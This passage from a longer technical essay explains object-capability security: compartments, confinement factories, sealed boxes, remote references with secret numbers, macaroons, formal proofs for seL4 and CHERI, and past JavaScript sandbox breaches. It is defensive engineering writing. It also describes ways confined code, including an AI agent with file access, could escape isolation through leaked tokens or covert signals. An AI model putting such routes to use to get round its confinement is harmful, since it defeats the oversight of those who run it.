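  new Compartment({ globals: state, __options__: true }).evaluate(code);
```

Endo claims that code in a new compartment starts with access to only one changeable object, the compartment's own global object, and can't perform input or output or measure time. The code can still run forever or use up all the memory. The claim covers only what the compartment itself provides, so if the caller puts something in `state` that gives access to the disk, the code has that access too.

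### Running a stranger's program that cannot report back

Loader isolation makes the confinement problem solvable for programs that communicate only through references. Miller explains the idea with a pocket calculator from before wireless. The buyer may not trust the manufacturer, and may even doubt the answers, but can type in private figures without worrying that the calculator will send them anywhere, because it has no wires.

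To get the same assurance from software, the manufacturer and the customer both use a factory, an object that holds the program's code and creates running copies. This is a JavaScript version of Miller's code:

```js
const genuine = new WeakSet();

function makeFactory(code) {
  if (typeof code !== "string") throw Error("text only");
  const factory = harden({ create: state => load(code, state) });
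  genuine.add(factory);
  return factory;
}

const isFactory = x => genuine.has(x);
```

The manufacturer calls `makeFactory` with the text of the calculator program and sends the resulting factory to the customer. The customer calls `isFactory` to check that the object came from `makeFactory`, then calls `create` with an empty set of references and gets a working calculator.

The calculator starts with no references from the manufacturer, because text can't contain them, and none from the customer, because the set was empty. The factory returns the calculator without keeping a reference to it. So when the customer sends the calculator private figures, the calculator can't send them to anyone else. If the customer creates two calculators, they can't communicate with each other either.

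The colouring proof is not enough to show this, because the manufacturer and the customer must be connected for the factory to get from one to the other. The argument also depends on the few lines of code above, which both sides have to rely on, and on the customer being the only object that connects the calculator to everything else. The calculator can get a reference to the manufacturer only if the customer's code sends it one, or sends it something that leads to one.

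It matters that the customer receives a factory rather than a running calculator, because the manufacturer could have endowed a running calculator with a reference for sending messages home. Such a calculator might behave exactly like one the factory makes, and the customer can't look inside it to check. For the same reason, Miller doesn't claim that one can confine a program one merely comes across.

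The manufacturer benefits too, because the factory has no function that reveals the code. (JavaScript weakens this half of the bargain, because the customer can convert any function that the calculator returns back into its source text.)

Miller's factory is stricter than the ones in real systems. In KeyKOS, the manufacturer could put references, called holes, into a factory in advance, and the factory passed the customer's check only if the customer approved of them. KeyKOS and EROS also had a read-only capability that let a program observe changes but never cause any, even by following further references. With such a capability, a calculator could read improved formulas from the manufacturer and still have no way to reply.

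None of this covers indirect signals. A calculator might, for instance, use more or less memory depending on the customer's figures, and another program on the machine might detect the difference. Lampson's original problem included such signals, but Miller says he deals only with overt communication.

### What each layer removes and what it costs

A builder can close these routes in the programming language, the operating system, the processor or the format programs arrive in. The table compares five mechanisms.

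| Mechanism | Routes it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe-E (language subset) | All six, for code that passes the verifier | Unchecked Java in the same program | Little existing code passes, and the safe library is small |
| Hardened JavaScript (language subset) | Changeable globals, magic names and reflection; JavaScript itself prevents forging | Scripts that run before `lockdown` | Some libraries need small changes |
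| seL4 (kernel) | System calls on global names, forged kernel references, reading another process's memory | Anything inside one process | Builders have to supply files, drivers and networking as separate programs |
| CHERI (hardware) | Forged pointers, even in C and C++ | System calls on global names, changeable globals | New processors, recompiled programs and larger pointers |
| WebAssembly (program format) | System calls and magic names, except for what the host supplies | Anything inside one module | Someone has to choose or write every import |

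The language subsets work on the smallest scale, since every object can have its own set of references. Passing a reference adds no overhead beyond an ordinary function call, but all the code has to follow the subset's rules. Mettler and colleagues say that most existing Java code will not be valid Joe-E, and that the biggest difficulty is designing programs around capabilities, which few programmers have learned to do. Their main test was Waterken, a web server with about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of unrestricted Java. The unrestricted code still needs the same careful review as any other Java, because it could break the guarantees for the rest.

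Joe-E looks dormant. Its public repository is an automatic export from Google Code, a hosting service that has since closed, and its release notes refer to Java 1.6, which came out in 2006. Joe-E is now more useful as a list of what to check in a language than as a tool.

Van Cutsem names the companies Agoric, Moddable and Salesforce among the users of Hardened JavaScript, and Endo also lists the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask. But it is still a library, not part of the language. Van Cutsem reports that JavaScript has no standard way to isolate a module, and that compartments are still at Stage 1, an early step in the JavaScript standards committee's process. Most existing libraries run unchanged under Hardened JavaScript. Failures usually occur when a program gives one of its own objects a new version of a function such as `toString`. The assignment fails if the built-in original is frozen,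 and the programmer has to rewrite that line.

seL4, a small kernel known for its machine-checked proofs, follows the same principle as KeyKOS. Programs name capabilities by their place in a table that only the kernel can change, and a program even needs a capability to a region of memory before it can create a new kernel object there. The kernel knows nothing about file names. A file server can offer them, but only to programs that hold a capability to the server. This works for machine code in any language, which Joe-E cannot offer. On the other hand, the kernel can't tell apart the objects inside one process. If a process holds ten capabilities, a bug anywhere in it can misuse all ten.

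CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, protects pointers inside a process. Each pointer carries the limits of the memory it covers and the operations it permits, and the hardware keeps a hidden one-bit tag to mark it as genuine. If a program overwrites a pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the pointer can no longer be used. Instructions can narrow a pointer's limits but can't widen them. The forged C++ pointer from the start of the checklist would have no tag, so it would fail. CHERI doesn't by itself stop a program from calling `open` with a path name, so it needs an operating system that does.

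WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that run in browsers and on servers. A module in this format has its own memory and can call only its own functions and the ones its host supplies, which are its imports. A JavaScript host could load a module and let it do nothing but add numbers to the log:

```js
await WebAssembly.instantiate(bytes, {
  env: { append: n => log.write(String(n)) }
});
```

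The second argument corresponds to `state` in Miller's loader, so this is a form of loader isolation that many programmers already use without calling it that. How well it isolates the module depends on what the host passes in that argument. An import that opens any file by path name would bring back the problem of Unix. If the module was compiled from C, its pointers are numbers within its own memory, so one faulty part of the module can corrupt the others.

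These mechanisms combine well because each leaves open a route that another closes. Endo recommends using compartments together with coarser boundaries, such as separate processes, and insists on a separate process for any guest program that needs a precise clock.

### E's magic names, trademarks and sealed boxes

Three features of object-capability systems look as though they might be a fourth route.

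Besides the harmless values mentioned earlier, E's loader gives every new program a magic name for the loader itself. This is harmless too, because a program can always write an interpreter that does whatever the loader does, only more slowly. Either way, the new object gets nothing that its creator didn't have.

A trademark shows where an object came from. The set `genuine` in the factory code is one. Only `makeFactory` can add objects to it, and anyone with `isFactory` can test for them. The customer can test only an object to which the customer already holds a reference, and learns only yes or no. This limits the apparent break in encapsulation, which arises because the object never chose to reveal the answer. Miller points out that trademarks can be built from ordinary objects, as here, so a system with built-in trademarks is still within his model. He concedes that his definition of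 loader isolation is too strict to allow E's own version of trademarks. He believes the conflict is mostly harmless but doesn't give his reasons, and he avoids using trademarks inside loaded code.

Sealed boxes are the hardest case. A sealer function puts a reference in a box, and its matching unsealer takes it out. Suppose the bookkeeping program wants to send an accountant's program a reference to the customer records, but can reach that program only through a courier program it doesn't trust. The bookkeeping program seals the reference and gives the box to the courier, which can't open it and passes it on. The accountant's program opens the box with the unsealer and now has a reference to the records, which the courier could never use.

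It seems that the courier has passed on a reference it didn't hold, which the rule for introduction forbids. A few lines of code show what happens instead:

```js
function makeSealerPair() {
  let shared;
  const seal = item => harden({ open() { shared = item; } });
  const unseal = box => {
    shared = undefined;
    box.open();
    const item = shared;
    shared = undefined;
    return item;
  };
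  return harden([seal, unseal]);
}
```

The box is an ordinary object that `seal` creates and endows with the reference. Anyone who has the box can call `open`, but this only copies the reference into the variable `shared`, which nobody outside the pair can read. The unsealer calls `open` and then reads `shared`. Every step is therefore an endowment or an introduction. The courier passed on a reference to the box, which it did hold, and the accountant's program got the records from the unsealer as a return value.

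Miller traces both trademarks and sealers to a 1973 paper by James Morris, and compares trademarks to digital signatures and sealers to public-key encryption, which nobody had published at the time. Some systems have sealing built in, and CHERI does it in the processor. Even in these systems, an auditor should draw an arrow from the box to its contents, as if somebody had written the code above. Neither the box nor the unsealer alone lets the courier use the records, but a courier that obtained both could read everything.

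## Keeping the rule between machines, where a reference is a secret string

A compiler, kernel or processor can protect references because programs have to go through it. Two computers with different owners have no such intermediary between them, and each owner can run any software and send any bits over the network. A reference to an object on another machine therefore has to travel as bits, and anyone who learns those bits can send them too.

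Miller wanted E's references to work across a network. He lists four properties that Java references have and C++ pointers lack: a message arrives unaltered, only its target receives it, nobody can make a reference they weren't given, and nobody can divert someone else's messages to themselves. An encrypted connection like the ones web browsers use provides the first two. E's network protocol, Pluribus, adds the other two.

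### What a remote reference contains

Every E object is in a vat, which is roughly a process, with a memory full of objects and one thread that runs them. A reference to an object in another vat has three parts.

- The vat's fingerprint. Each new vat generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The fingerprint is a short digest of the public key.
- A search path, which is a list of network addresses where the vat might be.
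- A Swiss number, which is a large random number that the vat generates for the object when it first sends out a reference to it. Miller named it after the popular idea of Swiss bank accounts, where knowing the number is enough to get access.

Ordinary objects never handle these parts. If Alice has a reference to Carol, who is on another machine, Alice's code holds a local reference to a proxy, an object in her own vat that forwards messages to Carol's vat.

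### How Alice introduces Bob to Carol

Alice could be the bookkeeping program, Bob the accountant's program and Carol the customer records, each on its own computer. Alice holds references to the other two, so her vat already has an encrypted connection to each of theirs.

1. Alice sends Bob a message containing her reference to Carol. Alice's vat converts the reference into its three parts and sends them to Bob's vat.
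2. Bob's vat tries the addresses in the search path. It asks whatever answers for its public key and checks the key against the fingerprint.
3. The other side proves that it knows the private key, and the two vats agree on a fresh key to encrypt their connection.
4. Only then does Bob's vat send Carol's Swiss number.
5. Bob can now use Carol through a proxy in his own vat.

The fingerprint keeps out impostors. Someone who takes over Carol's network address can answer in step 2 but can't complete step 3 without the private key. If Bob's vat sent the Swiss number before step 3 was complete, the impostor could take it to the real vat and use Carol.

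The Swiss number prevents forging. If Carol's vat numbered its objects 1, 2, 3 and so on, anyone with a reference to object 2 could ask for object 3. The search path doesn't need this protection, because an attacker who alters it can stop Bob from finding Carol but can't get Bob's vat to accept something else as Carol.

Browsers rely on certificate authorities, companies that vouch for which key belongs to which website, and a mistake by one of them can let in an impostor. Pluribus doesn't need them because Bob wants whichever object Alice meant, rather than a vat with a particular name, and Alice supplied the fingerprint.

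All this assumes that Alice's vat already has secure connections, which a newly started vat doesn't. For first contact, a suitably authorized object in Carol's vat can request a string that starts with `captp://` and contains the same three parts. Somebody then has to get the string to Alice's vat. Miller suggests that one operator could read it to the other over the phone or send it by encrypted email. This is an initial condition in the reference graph. The people who carry the string are responsible for keeping it secret.

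Alice can't tell whether Bob's vat follows the rules. Its owner may have modified it so that any object there can steal references from any other. Miller argues that such a theft looks the same to Alice as Bob giving the reference to his neighbour, which Bob could always do. Her programmer can therefore treat the whole vat as one object. The colouring proof still works if each suspect vat is treated as one point, though it can no longer separate the objects inside. Pluribus doesn't stop anyone from flooding a vat with traffic or observing which vats communicate.

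### How hard the number is to guess

Suppose a vat has a million live objects, each with its own random 128-bit number, and an attacker makes a billion guesses per second for a year. (It is hard to imagine a server that would answer that many.) The chance of hitting any of the objects is at most the number of guesses times the number of objects, divided by the number of possible values:

```
guesses = 10^9 per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 3.15 × 10^16
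chance  ≤ (3.15 × 10^16 × 10^6) / 2^128
        = (3.15 × 10^22) / (3.4 × 10^38)
        ≈ 9 × 10^-17
```

That is about one chance in 11 quadrillion. With 32-bit numbers, about one guess in 4,300 would succeed, so an attacker making only a thousand guesses per second would find an object about every four seconds.

The calculation depends on the numbers being random. If the vat's generator starts from the current time in milliseconds, an attacker who knows the day it started has only 86.4 million starting points to try, however long the numbers are.

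### When someone finds the string

Few attackers will bother to guess the string if they can read it somewhere. Miller says that his `captp://` strings are as safe as other references "provided that they are conveyed securely", but this condition is hard to meet in practice. An administrator might put the string for the customer records in a configuration file so that the bookkeeping program can reconnect after a restart. A nightly backup copies the file, an error report includes the string, and a colleague pastes it into a chat. Anyone who can read one of these copies can use the records, as can an AI agent with access to the same files.

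This is in effect a fourth route. The person who wrote the configuration file didn't need a reference to the reader, and may not have known that the reader existed. The colouring proof also fails, because a message containing only data can now lead to a new arrow. Even if all the programs drop their references to the records, a copy of the string in an old backup will still work unless the vat has stopped accepting the number.

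An auditor can repair the graph by finding every copy of the string, which is the hard part, and drawing an arrow to the records from everyone who can read a copy.

A system's builder can reduce the problem by limiting which objects may turn a reference into a string or a string into a reference. A program that can do neither and has no network connection can read the string but can't use it. It can still pass the string on through indirect signals, which can't leak a reference held in a kernel's table, so those signals are much more dangerous here. If the confined calculator can signal one bit per second through its memory use, it can leak a 128-bit Swiss number in 128 seconds, and the other parts of the reference may not be secret.

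### Making a stolen string less useful

A string that works for whoever presents it is called a bearer token. The most thorough remedy is to tie the token to its holder's key. The server then accepts it only from someone who proves that they know a particular private key, so a copy in a log is useless on its own. The private key is a secret too, but it never has to travel, and some computers can keep it in a chip that won't release it. The price is that Bob can't pass the token on just by copying it. He has to ask the server for a new one or sign a statement naming the next holder. (He can always forward other people's requests himself, and no kind of token prevents that.)

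Making tokens expire is simpler. If a token works for an hour, the tokens in last month's backup are useless, but a thief who reads the log as the program writes it can still use a token for most of its hour. A program that runs for weeks also needs some way to get new tokens. If it gets them with a password stored in its configuration file, the thief will look for the password instead.

Macaroons, a kind of token that researchers at Google proposed in 2014, limit what a stolen copy can do. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add conditions to it, but can't remove any. They rely on a function H, which combines a key and a text into a number and which nobody can feasibly run backwards. Suppose the server that holds the customer records has a secret key K:

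```
s0 = H(K,  "customer records")
s1 = H(s0, "read only")
s2 = H(s1, "before 17:00")
```

The server gives Alice the first text and s0. Alice adds the two conditions and sends Bob all three texts with s2. When Bob uses the token, the server starts from K, repeats the calculation, and checks that the result matches s2 and that the conditions hold. Bob can add a condition of his own in the same way. He would need s1 to remove "before 17:00", and he can't work out s1 from s2.

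Alice could do something similar with an intermediary object that refuses write requests, but she would have to keep that object running. With a macaroon she doesn't even need to contact the server. But an intermediary can enforce anything she can program, while a macaroon can only contain conditions that the server knows how to check. A condition such as "at most ten uses" also can't be checked from the token alone, because every server that accepts the token has to share one count.

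A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who finds Bob's copy can read the records until five o'clock. Its conditions can include an expiry time and the holder's public key, so all three remedies can be used together. I expect the key to matter most for a token that will end up in a configuration file, because the other two remedies only limit the damage.

### What current protocols do

Cap'n Proto is a protocol for calling objects on other machines, based heavily on CapTP, the E protocol that gave Miller's strings their prefix. It mostly avoids secret numbers. According to Cap'n Proto's *RPC Protocol*, the host gives each object an ID that is specific to one connection. Like file descriptors, the IDs only select from a table of what the host has already sent over that connection, so they can be small and predictable, and someone who finds "object 7" in a log learns nothing useful. The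 protocol doesn't specify encryption, so its users have to run it over a secure connection.

However, references stop working when the connection breaks. An optional feature lets a program save a capability as a persistent token and restore it on a new connection, but the token is again a string that somebody has to store.

Introductions between three machines are another optional feature. In the protocol's schema (Hackage has an older copy), Alice's vat sends Carol's vat a `Provide` message that identifies Bob's vat as the recipient. Alice's vat also directs Bob's vat to Carol's, where Bob's vat collects the reference with an `Accept` message. The documentation of the Go version, pkg.go.dev's *rpc* (2025), suggests how this could work if every vat has a key pair. Bob's vat would get the fingerprint of Carol's vat, hints on how to reach it and a number for this one handoff, while Carol's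 vat would get the fingerprint of Bob's.

These are nearly the three parts that Miller used, but Carol's vat now accepts only a particular recipient. A stranger who found the number would also need Bob's private key. This is safer but takes more messages. If Bob wants to pass the reference straight on to Dave, his vat first has to collect it from Carol's vat and then start a new handoff. pkg.go.dev describes two shortcuts, a signature from Bob's vat or an unguessable token that works for anyone, and notes that a network may disallow forwarding to avoid depending on either. Between processes on one machine, the handoff needs no secret. Alice's process can create a private connection and send one end to Bob's process and the other to Carol's, as file descriptors.

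If Bob's software doesn't support the handoff, Bob gets a proxy in Alice's vat, which forwards his calls. No secret is sent, but Alice's vat can read and change everything he sends, and he loses access when it shuts down. This fallback matters because handoff support has been slow to arrive. Handoffs were still missing after ten years when Cap'n Proto (2023) announced version 1.0 of the C++ implementation. Kenton Varda, who wrote it, said experience seemed to show that the missing features mattered less than he had thought. The Go interfaces for handoffs appear in an alpha release from October 2025. OCaml's *capnp-rpc* lists saved capabilities and encryption as complete, which is one level short of handoffs.

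An introduction can also give Bob more than Alice intended. Popham (2015), in *Bootstrap interface availability after third party introduction*, asked whether a vat would offer its bootstrap object, the one that new connections start with, to a program that had connected only to collect another object. Varda answered that the bootstrap object would be available on every connection through the same network. So if Carol's vat uses a powerful administration object as its bootstrap object, introducing Bob to Carol gives him that too. The builder should choose a bootstrap object that is safe for any caller to have.

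Varda's newer protocol, Cap'n Web, is for JavaScript programs in browsers and on servers. Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) explains that each side keeps a table of the objects it has exposed, and that entry zero is its main interface. In the example, a client calls `authenticate` on that interface with an API key and gets back a session object. The client can't forge a session object, and doesn't have to present the key with each later call. But the API key is an ordinary bearer token, so anyone who finds it can get a session object of their own. Capabilities protect the calls made after authentication, but authentication itself depends on the client keeping the key secret.

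OCapN is an attempt to give different object-capability systems a common network protocol. Spritely Institute's *Introducing OCapN, interoperable capabilities over the network* reports that by early 2023 two versions of Goblins, written in different dialects of Scheme, could send each other messages over it. Spritely also contributed handoffs that use certificates (signed statements), whereas Pluribus relies on the Swiss number alone.

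OCapN isn't yet a finished standard. In *capnweb*, a mailing-list thread started by Nagra (2025), Varda admitted that he hadn't known OCapN had working implementations, because its website didn't seem to mention them. Kris Kowal, who works on OCapN, replied that the group had settled most of the data format, apart from errors. He was still working on a common way for machines to prove their identity and encrypt their connections over any kind of network. The link format he sketched contains a public key, a Swiss number and a list of places to look.

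## Checking that no other route is left: proofs, reviews and attacks

A builder who closes every route on a checklist may still miss one that isn't on it. An early attempt to build a secure subset of Fortran failed completely because its implementers overlooked some consequences of one construct, the assigned GOTO, which jumps to a place in the program specified by a variable. Nobody can show by testing alone that a system has no such gap, so people rely on mathematical proofs, expert reviews and the record of successful attacks. Proofs can cover every possible program, but only within a model that somebody has written down.

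### EROS: a check before the program starts

EROS has its own version of the KeyKOS factory, called a constructor. Before the customer starts a program, the constructor tests whether that program could send anything out. In a mailing-list exchange about confinement, Shapiro (2005), who designed EROS, explained that the system can compute the answer when it creates the program, and that whoever requested the program can learn it. According to Shapiro, the test is static, meaning that it checks the capabilities the program would start with rather than watching the program run.

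A static test is useful only if a program that starts without a way out can never find one later. Shapiro and Weber published a proof in 2000 that if the test succeeds, the program can't affect anything outside itself except through capabilities the customer has approved, whatever its code does. A reading list from the Cambridge Computer Laboratory describes the result as a proof that EROS uses a correct test of confinement.

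The proof was about a model of EROS, and nobody formally connected the model to the kernel's code. A programming mistake in the kernel could therefore have opened a route that the proof excluded. Shapiro conceded that EROS might have bugs, but thought this was still much better than POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. POSIX has no comprehensive definition of correct behaviour, so he described its faults as irritations rather than bugs.

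### seL4: a proof that reaches the code

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves two theorems about seL4, a kernel in practical use. The proofs were done in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. An earlier project had proved that seL4's C code does what its specification says, so the theorems also apply to the C code.

A running seL4 system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities. To keep the reasoning manageable, the builder sorts everything in the system into groups, usually one per component, and writes a policy that says what each group may do to each other group. For example, one group may send messages to a second and read the memory of a third. The theorems then say:

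- **Integrity.** When the kernel carries out a request from a component, it changes only things that the policy allows that component to change.
- **Authority confinement.** After the request, the capabilities in the system still fit within the policy.

Authority confinement is the closest thing to the colouring proof for a real kernel, and it distinguishes exchanging data from passing capabilities. A message in seL4 can carry a capability only if the sender's capability to the channel includes a right called Grant. Without Grant, two components can exchange any amount of data, but neither can introduce the other to anything. An earlier proof about a simplified model of seL4 was more like the colouring proof. It grouped all the components joined by Grant connections in either direction, and showed that this grouping limits how authority can spread.

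The 2011 theorems apply only to components that don't have complete control over another group, and the policy must treat any two groups with a Grant connection as having complete control over each other. A component that can pass capabilities to another group therefore falls outside the theorems, and somebody has to examine its code.

Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks and must not let information flow between them. A copy of Linux routes the traffic. When the user switches networks, a small manager program destroys that copy and starts a fresh one with access to the other network. The theorems cover Linux, despite its millions of lines of unverified code, but not the manager, which needs access to both networks. The manager is a relied-upon object, meaning one whose behaviour somebody has examined and counts on. The Host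 in the bug-fixing example would be one too, since it holds the Mailer and sets up the Orchestrator.

The proof took about ten person-months over four months and came to 10,500 lines. It revealed no integrity violations and required no changes to the kernel. An earlier proof had already exposed a few access-control violations in the specification. They involved rights that made little sense, such as a read-only capability to a thread, and the team removed those rights. The team also knew of a fast way for a client to call a server, but it gave the client so much authority over the server that both had to be in the same group, so builders couldn't use it between components that distrust each other.

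The team's two earlier attempts to show that seL4 follows a standard abstract model of capabilities step by step had run into trouble because one kernel call can amount to several of the model's steps. Partway through a call, a capability needed for the next step might already have moved or disappeared. The team avoided this problem by comparing the system with a fixed policy before and after each call.

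The proof also required a complete list of the forms authority can take in the kernel, which include more than the capabilities in a component's table. A thread waiting to finish sending a message has authority to finish, because for speed the kernel doesn't check the capability again. Page tables, which determine what memory a program can use, and the kernel's record of who receives each hardware interrupt are also forms of authority. A reference graph drawn from the capability tables alone would leave out these arrows.

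The 2011 theorems limit what a component can change, but not what it can find out. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later proved information-flow security for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. According to the seL4 white paper, the kernel is still the only operating system that is both capability-based and formally verified. That is the project's own claim, but it fits the view of Klein, Murray and colleagues in *Provable Security* that security proofs of this kind would remain too hard for large mainstream operating systems.

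### CHERI: a proof about the processor

A proof about a kernel assumes that the processor works correctly. For CHERI and for Morello, Arm's prototype based on the same design, researchers have proved that no sequence of ordinary instructions can give a program a capability from outside the set it can already reach. This set includes the capabilities in the processor's registers, those the program can load from memory by using them, and so on for any number of steps. The program can still lose capabilities or narrow them.

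The guarantee lasts only until control passes to code with its own capabilities, such as the operating system after an error. It covers the instructions as specified, so a chip that departs from the specification could still have a security hole. And if the operating system gives a program a capability to all of memory at the start, the theorem still holds but doesn't restrict the program's access to memory. According to the CHERI project's final report, *CRASH-worthy Trustworthy Systems Research and Development*, the project was funded from 2010 to 2019 and spent the last few years mainly working with Arm.

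### JavaScript, and what a proof about the graph leaves out

Language proofs deal with much smaller units than a kernel's components. Maffeis and colleagues defined what it means for a language to be capability-safe, then proved that a JavaScript subset based on Caja fits the definition. Caja was Google's tool for making untrusted scripts safe to include in a page, and Google has since retired it. Devriese and colleagues restate the definition for λJS, a small mathematical model of JavaScript. The authority of a piece of code, in this definition, covers every memory location it can reach by following references, however many steps that takes. The language then has to meet four conditions:

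- Code reads and writes only locations that it had authority over or that it created.
- Running the code doesn't give it authority over any other locations.
- If the code writes to nothing that an object can reach, the object's authority stays the same.
- If the code does write to something the object can reach, the object gains at most the code's own authority plus authority over newly created locations.

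The last two are Miller's "only connectivity begets connectivity" and a companion rule called "no authority amplification".

Devriese and colleagues show that a language can meet all four conditions and still be useless for object-capability programming. They add an operation called `deepInspect`, which returns every reference a given object holds, so no object can keep anything private. The conditions still hold, because anyone with a reference to an object already counted as having authority over whatever that object could reach.

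The colouring proof has the same limitation. If A holds a reference to B, and B holds one to C, all three have the same colour. Suppose A now reads B's private variables and takes the reference to C. The new arrow from A to C joins two objects of the same colour, so the proof still holds. A proof about the graph alone can therefore be correct even for a language in which any object can read another's private state.

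Reasoning from the graph alone has also led people to underestimate capability systems. Miller and Shapiro blame it for the supposed proofs that such systems can't withdraw access or confine a program.

### A ticket dispenser

One of Devriese and colleagues' own examples shows what a stronger theorem adds. In JavaScript it looks roughly like this:

```js
function runTickets(stranger) {
  let next = 0;
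  const take = harden(() => {
    const ticket = next;
    next = next + 2;
    return ticket;
  });
  stranger(take);
  return next;
}
```

The stranger's code gets a reference to `take`, and `take` can change `next`, so the graph has arrows from the stranger to `take` and from `take` to `next`. The graph rules therefore don't rule out the stranger setting `next` to −7. Anyone who reads the code can see that this won't happen, and that if `runTickets` returns, it returns a nonnegative even number.

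Devriese and colleagues prove this in a way that works for any stranger:

1. The variable `next` comes into existence during the call, so the stranger's code can't already contain a reference to it.
2. The programmer states a rule: `next` is always even and never goes down.
3. The programmer checks that a call to `take` keeps the rule. It does, because each call adds 2.
4. A general theorem about the language says that code which starts with only rule-keeping references will itself keep the rule.
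5. Since `next` starts at 0 and the stranger keeps the rule, the result is even and at least 0.

Step 4 needs only one proof per language. Proving step 3 takes about two paragraphs and requires knowledge of `take` but not of the stranger. Adding `deepInspect` to the language would make the theorem in step 4 false, because the stranger could then access `next` directly. Proving the theorem therefore also shows that the language has no such operation, which a proof of the four conditions doesn't show.

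The example assumes that integers have no upper limit. With Java's 32-bit integers, `next` would become negative after about 1.07 billion calls.

The method works only for rules that somebody could enforce by choosing what to hand the stranger. Such a rule has to let the stranger do nothing, use whatever it receives, and do one permitted thing after another. A limit such as "send only one email" is still possible if a variable records whether the email has gone out. The theorem can't guarantee what the stranger's code returns, or that it ever finishes.

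Another of their examples is a stack that lets one program send values to another. The sender gets only the `push` function, which adds a value, and the receiver gets only `pop`, which removes one. If the stack accepts any value, the sender can push the `push` function itself. The receiver can then pop it and add values as well. Every step is a legitimate introduction, so the graph rules allow it. The remedy is to make `push` reject anything except plain data, which has much the same effect as a seL4 channel without Grant.

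### Proving a wrapper once and reusing the result

This work has two shortcomings, according to Swasey, Garg and Dreyer's *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017). It provides no way to state what a reusable wrapper achieves so that other proofs can build on it, and no single general test for whether a program is safe to share with strangers. Under their own test, a program can safely share a value if no stranger's code could extract a direct reference to private state from it. They call such a value low-integrity.

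Here is a wrapper that lets others read a cell, a small object that stores one value:

```js
const readOnly = cell => harden(() => cell.get());
```

The wrapper is safe to share if the cell contains the number 2, but not if it contains the private list of entries from the log in the earlier example. A stranger who reads the cell then gets the list and can empty it without changing the cell. Swasey and colleagues prove that the wrapper is safe to share if everything one can read from the cell is safe to share. A log whose `read` function returns the original list instead of a copy fails the same test.

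They also prove a general theorem called robust safety. If a verified program gives strangers only values that pass the test, the program's own internal checks never fail, whatever the strangers do. They apply their method to sealed boxes, caretakers (intermediaries that forward messages until their owner switches them off) and membranes (which wrap every object that passes between two programs). A programmer who uses one of these can rely on its proven description instead of studying how it works inside.

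Coq, another proof-checking program, has checked all their results. But the results are about a small language they defined for the purpose, and don't cover an actual JavaScript engine, with its large library and its code for making programs run fast. Proofs about λJS don't cover one either. I would treat both as strong evidence that the designs work but weak evidence about any particular browser.

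### The DarpaBrowser review

Libraries and start-up code often fall outside a proof, so somebody has to read them. In 2002, David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the security of E, CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the review. Miller describes CapDesk as a "virus-safe desktop" and credits Marc Stiegler as the main developer of both CapDesk and the browser.

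The DarpaBrowser was a web browser designed on the assumption that the component that draws pages might be malicious. A reviewer can assess a design like this without finding out what that component does, but has to read whatever could give it a reference: E's loader, the list of Java classes and methods that E makes available, and the browser code that starts the component and answers its requests.

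The list is a likely source of trouble, because one wrong entry can undo the guarantee, and E's list had several wrong entries. A proof about the core of the language could be correct and still miss such an entry, because the error is in somebody's judgement about a library. Somebody has to make that judgement again whenever the library changes.

Tribble was an insider. Miller's thesis draws on papers they wrote together, and Miller thanks him for helping to keep E's development going. A reviewer who knows an unusual system well will probably find more flaws in a limited time. But I would give an insider's general approval less weight than any specific flaw they report, because other people can check the flaw.

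A language can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. With Joe-E's verifier, the reviewer needs to check only the unrestricted Java, the list of safe library methods, and whether each object's code hands out too much authority.

### What past breaches had in common

Many breaches date from Java's early years in web browsers. *Java Security* (Balfanz, Felten and colleagues, 1997) examined the language and three browsers that ran it (HotJava, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer) and found a significant number of flaws. Some were implementation errors. Others came from unintended interactions between browser features, which a proof about any one feature alone would not have revealed.

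The JavaScript breaches already described used different routes, and different kinds of evidence would have caught them:

| System | What went wrong | Route | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's restricted JavaScript | Applications could change built-in functions that the whole page shared | Changeable global variables | A proof about the graph, if its model included the built-in functions |
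| Yahoo's ADsafe | A library function returned an object that led to the whole page | An ordinary introduction by careless code | A proof about what the library gives out, or a review of its return values |
| SES before version 1.12.0 | Some of the surrounding page's variables were visible inside a compartment | Magic names | A review or test of how compartments work with ordinary page scripts |

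The attackers in these three cases used things that somebody had left in the shared environment or handed over by mistake, and none of them needed to forge a pointer. Three cases are too few to say how common each route is, and researchers tend to report the flaws they know how to look for. Still, the cases suggest that a reviewer with limited time should check libraries and start-up code before the language's basic rules.

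The ADsafe case also shows why "no other route" is too weak a goal, since the attacker needed only a permitted one.

A system with no published breaches may be secure, or it may be so obscure that nobody has tried to break it. A long list of repaired breaches may mean that the design is bad, or that many capable people have been looking for flaws.

### Which evidence to use first

I would check for published breaches first, because looking up a version number takes a few minutes and one unrepaired breach can show that another route is left. Suppose the Orchestrator and its helpers from the bug-fixing example run in separate compartments of one JavaScript program. If that program uses a version of SES older than 1.12.0, the builder should upgrade before anyone spends a day reading code.

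The next step is to find out which proofs apply, and to read their assumptions before their conclusions. If the whole program runs as one process on seL4, the kernel proofs establish limits on what the process can do to the rest of the machine, but they don't show that the Patcher and the Runner are separated inside it. Proofs about model languages support using wrappers between the two, but don't show whether this JavaScript engine follows the model.

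The review should come last because it takes the most work, and the earlier steps show which code the reviewer can skip. In this example the reviewer would read the scripts that run before `lockdown`, the set of references that each compartment starts with, and the Host and the Orchestrator, which control who gets which tool. They would also check whether the helper could use any value returned by a tool to reach something it should not. If somebody later adds a tool or upgrades a library, the lookup and the review of the changed parts must be repeated, but a proof about the language remains usable until the language changes.

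## Auditing permissions: working out who could come to reach what

If programs on a platform can acquire capabilities only by introduction, parenthood or endowment, an auditor can work out in advance which programs could ever get hold of which resources. Many audits list only current permissions, the arrows in today's reference graph. Such a list leaves out references an object may receive later, and resources it may use through another object without ever holding a reference to them.

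### Seven possible answers

Miller describes seven sets that an auditor might try to compute. Each contains pairs of objects, such as the Patcher and the Mailer from the bug-fixing example, where the first can reach the second.

| Set | Pairs it contains | Difficulty | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
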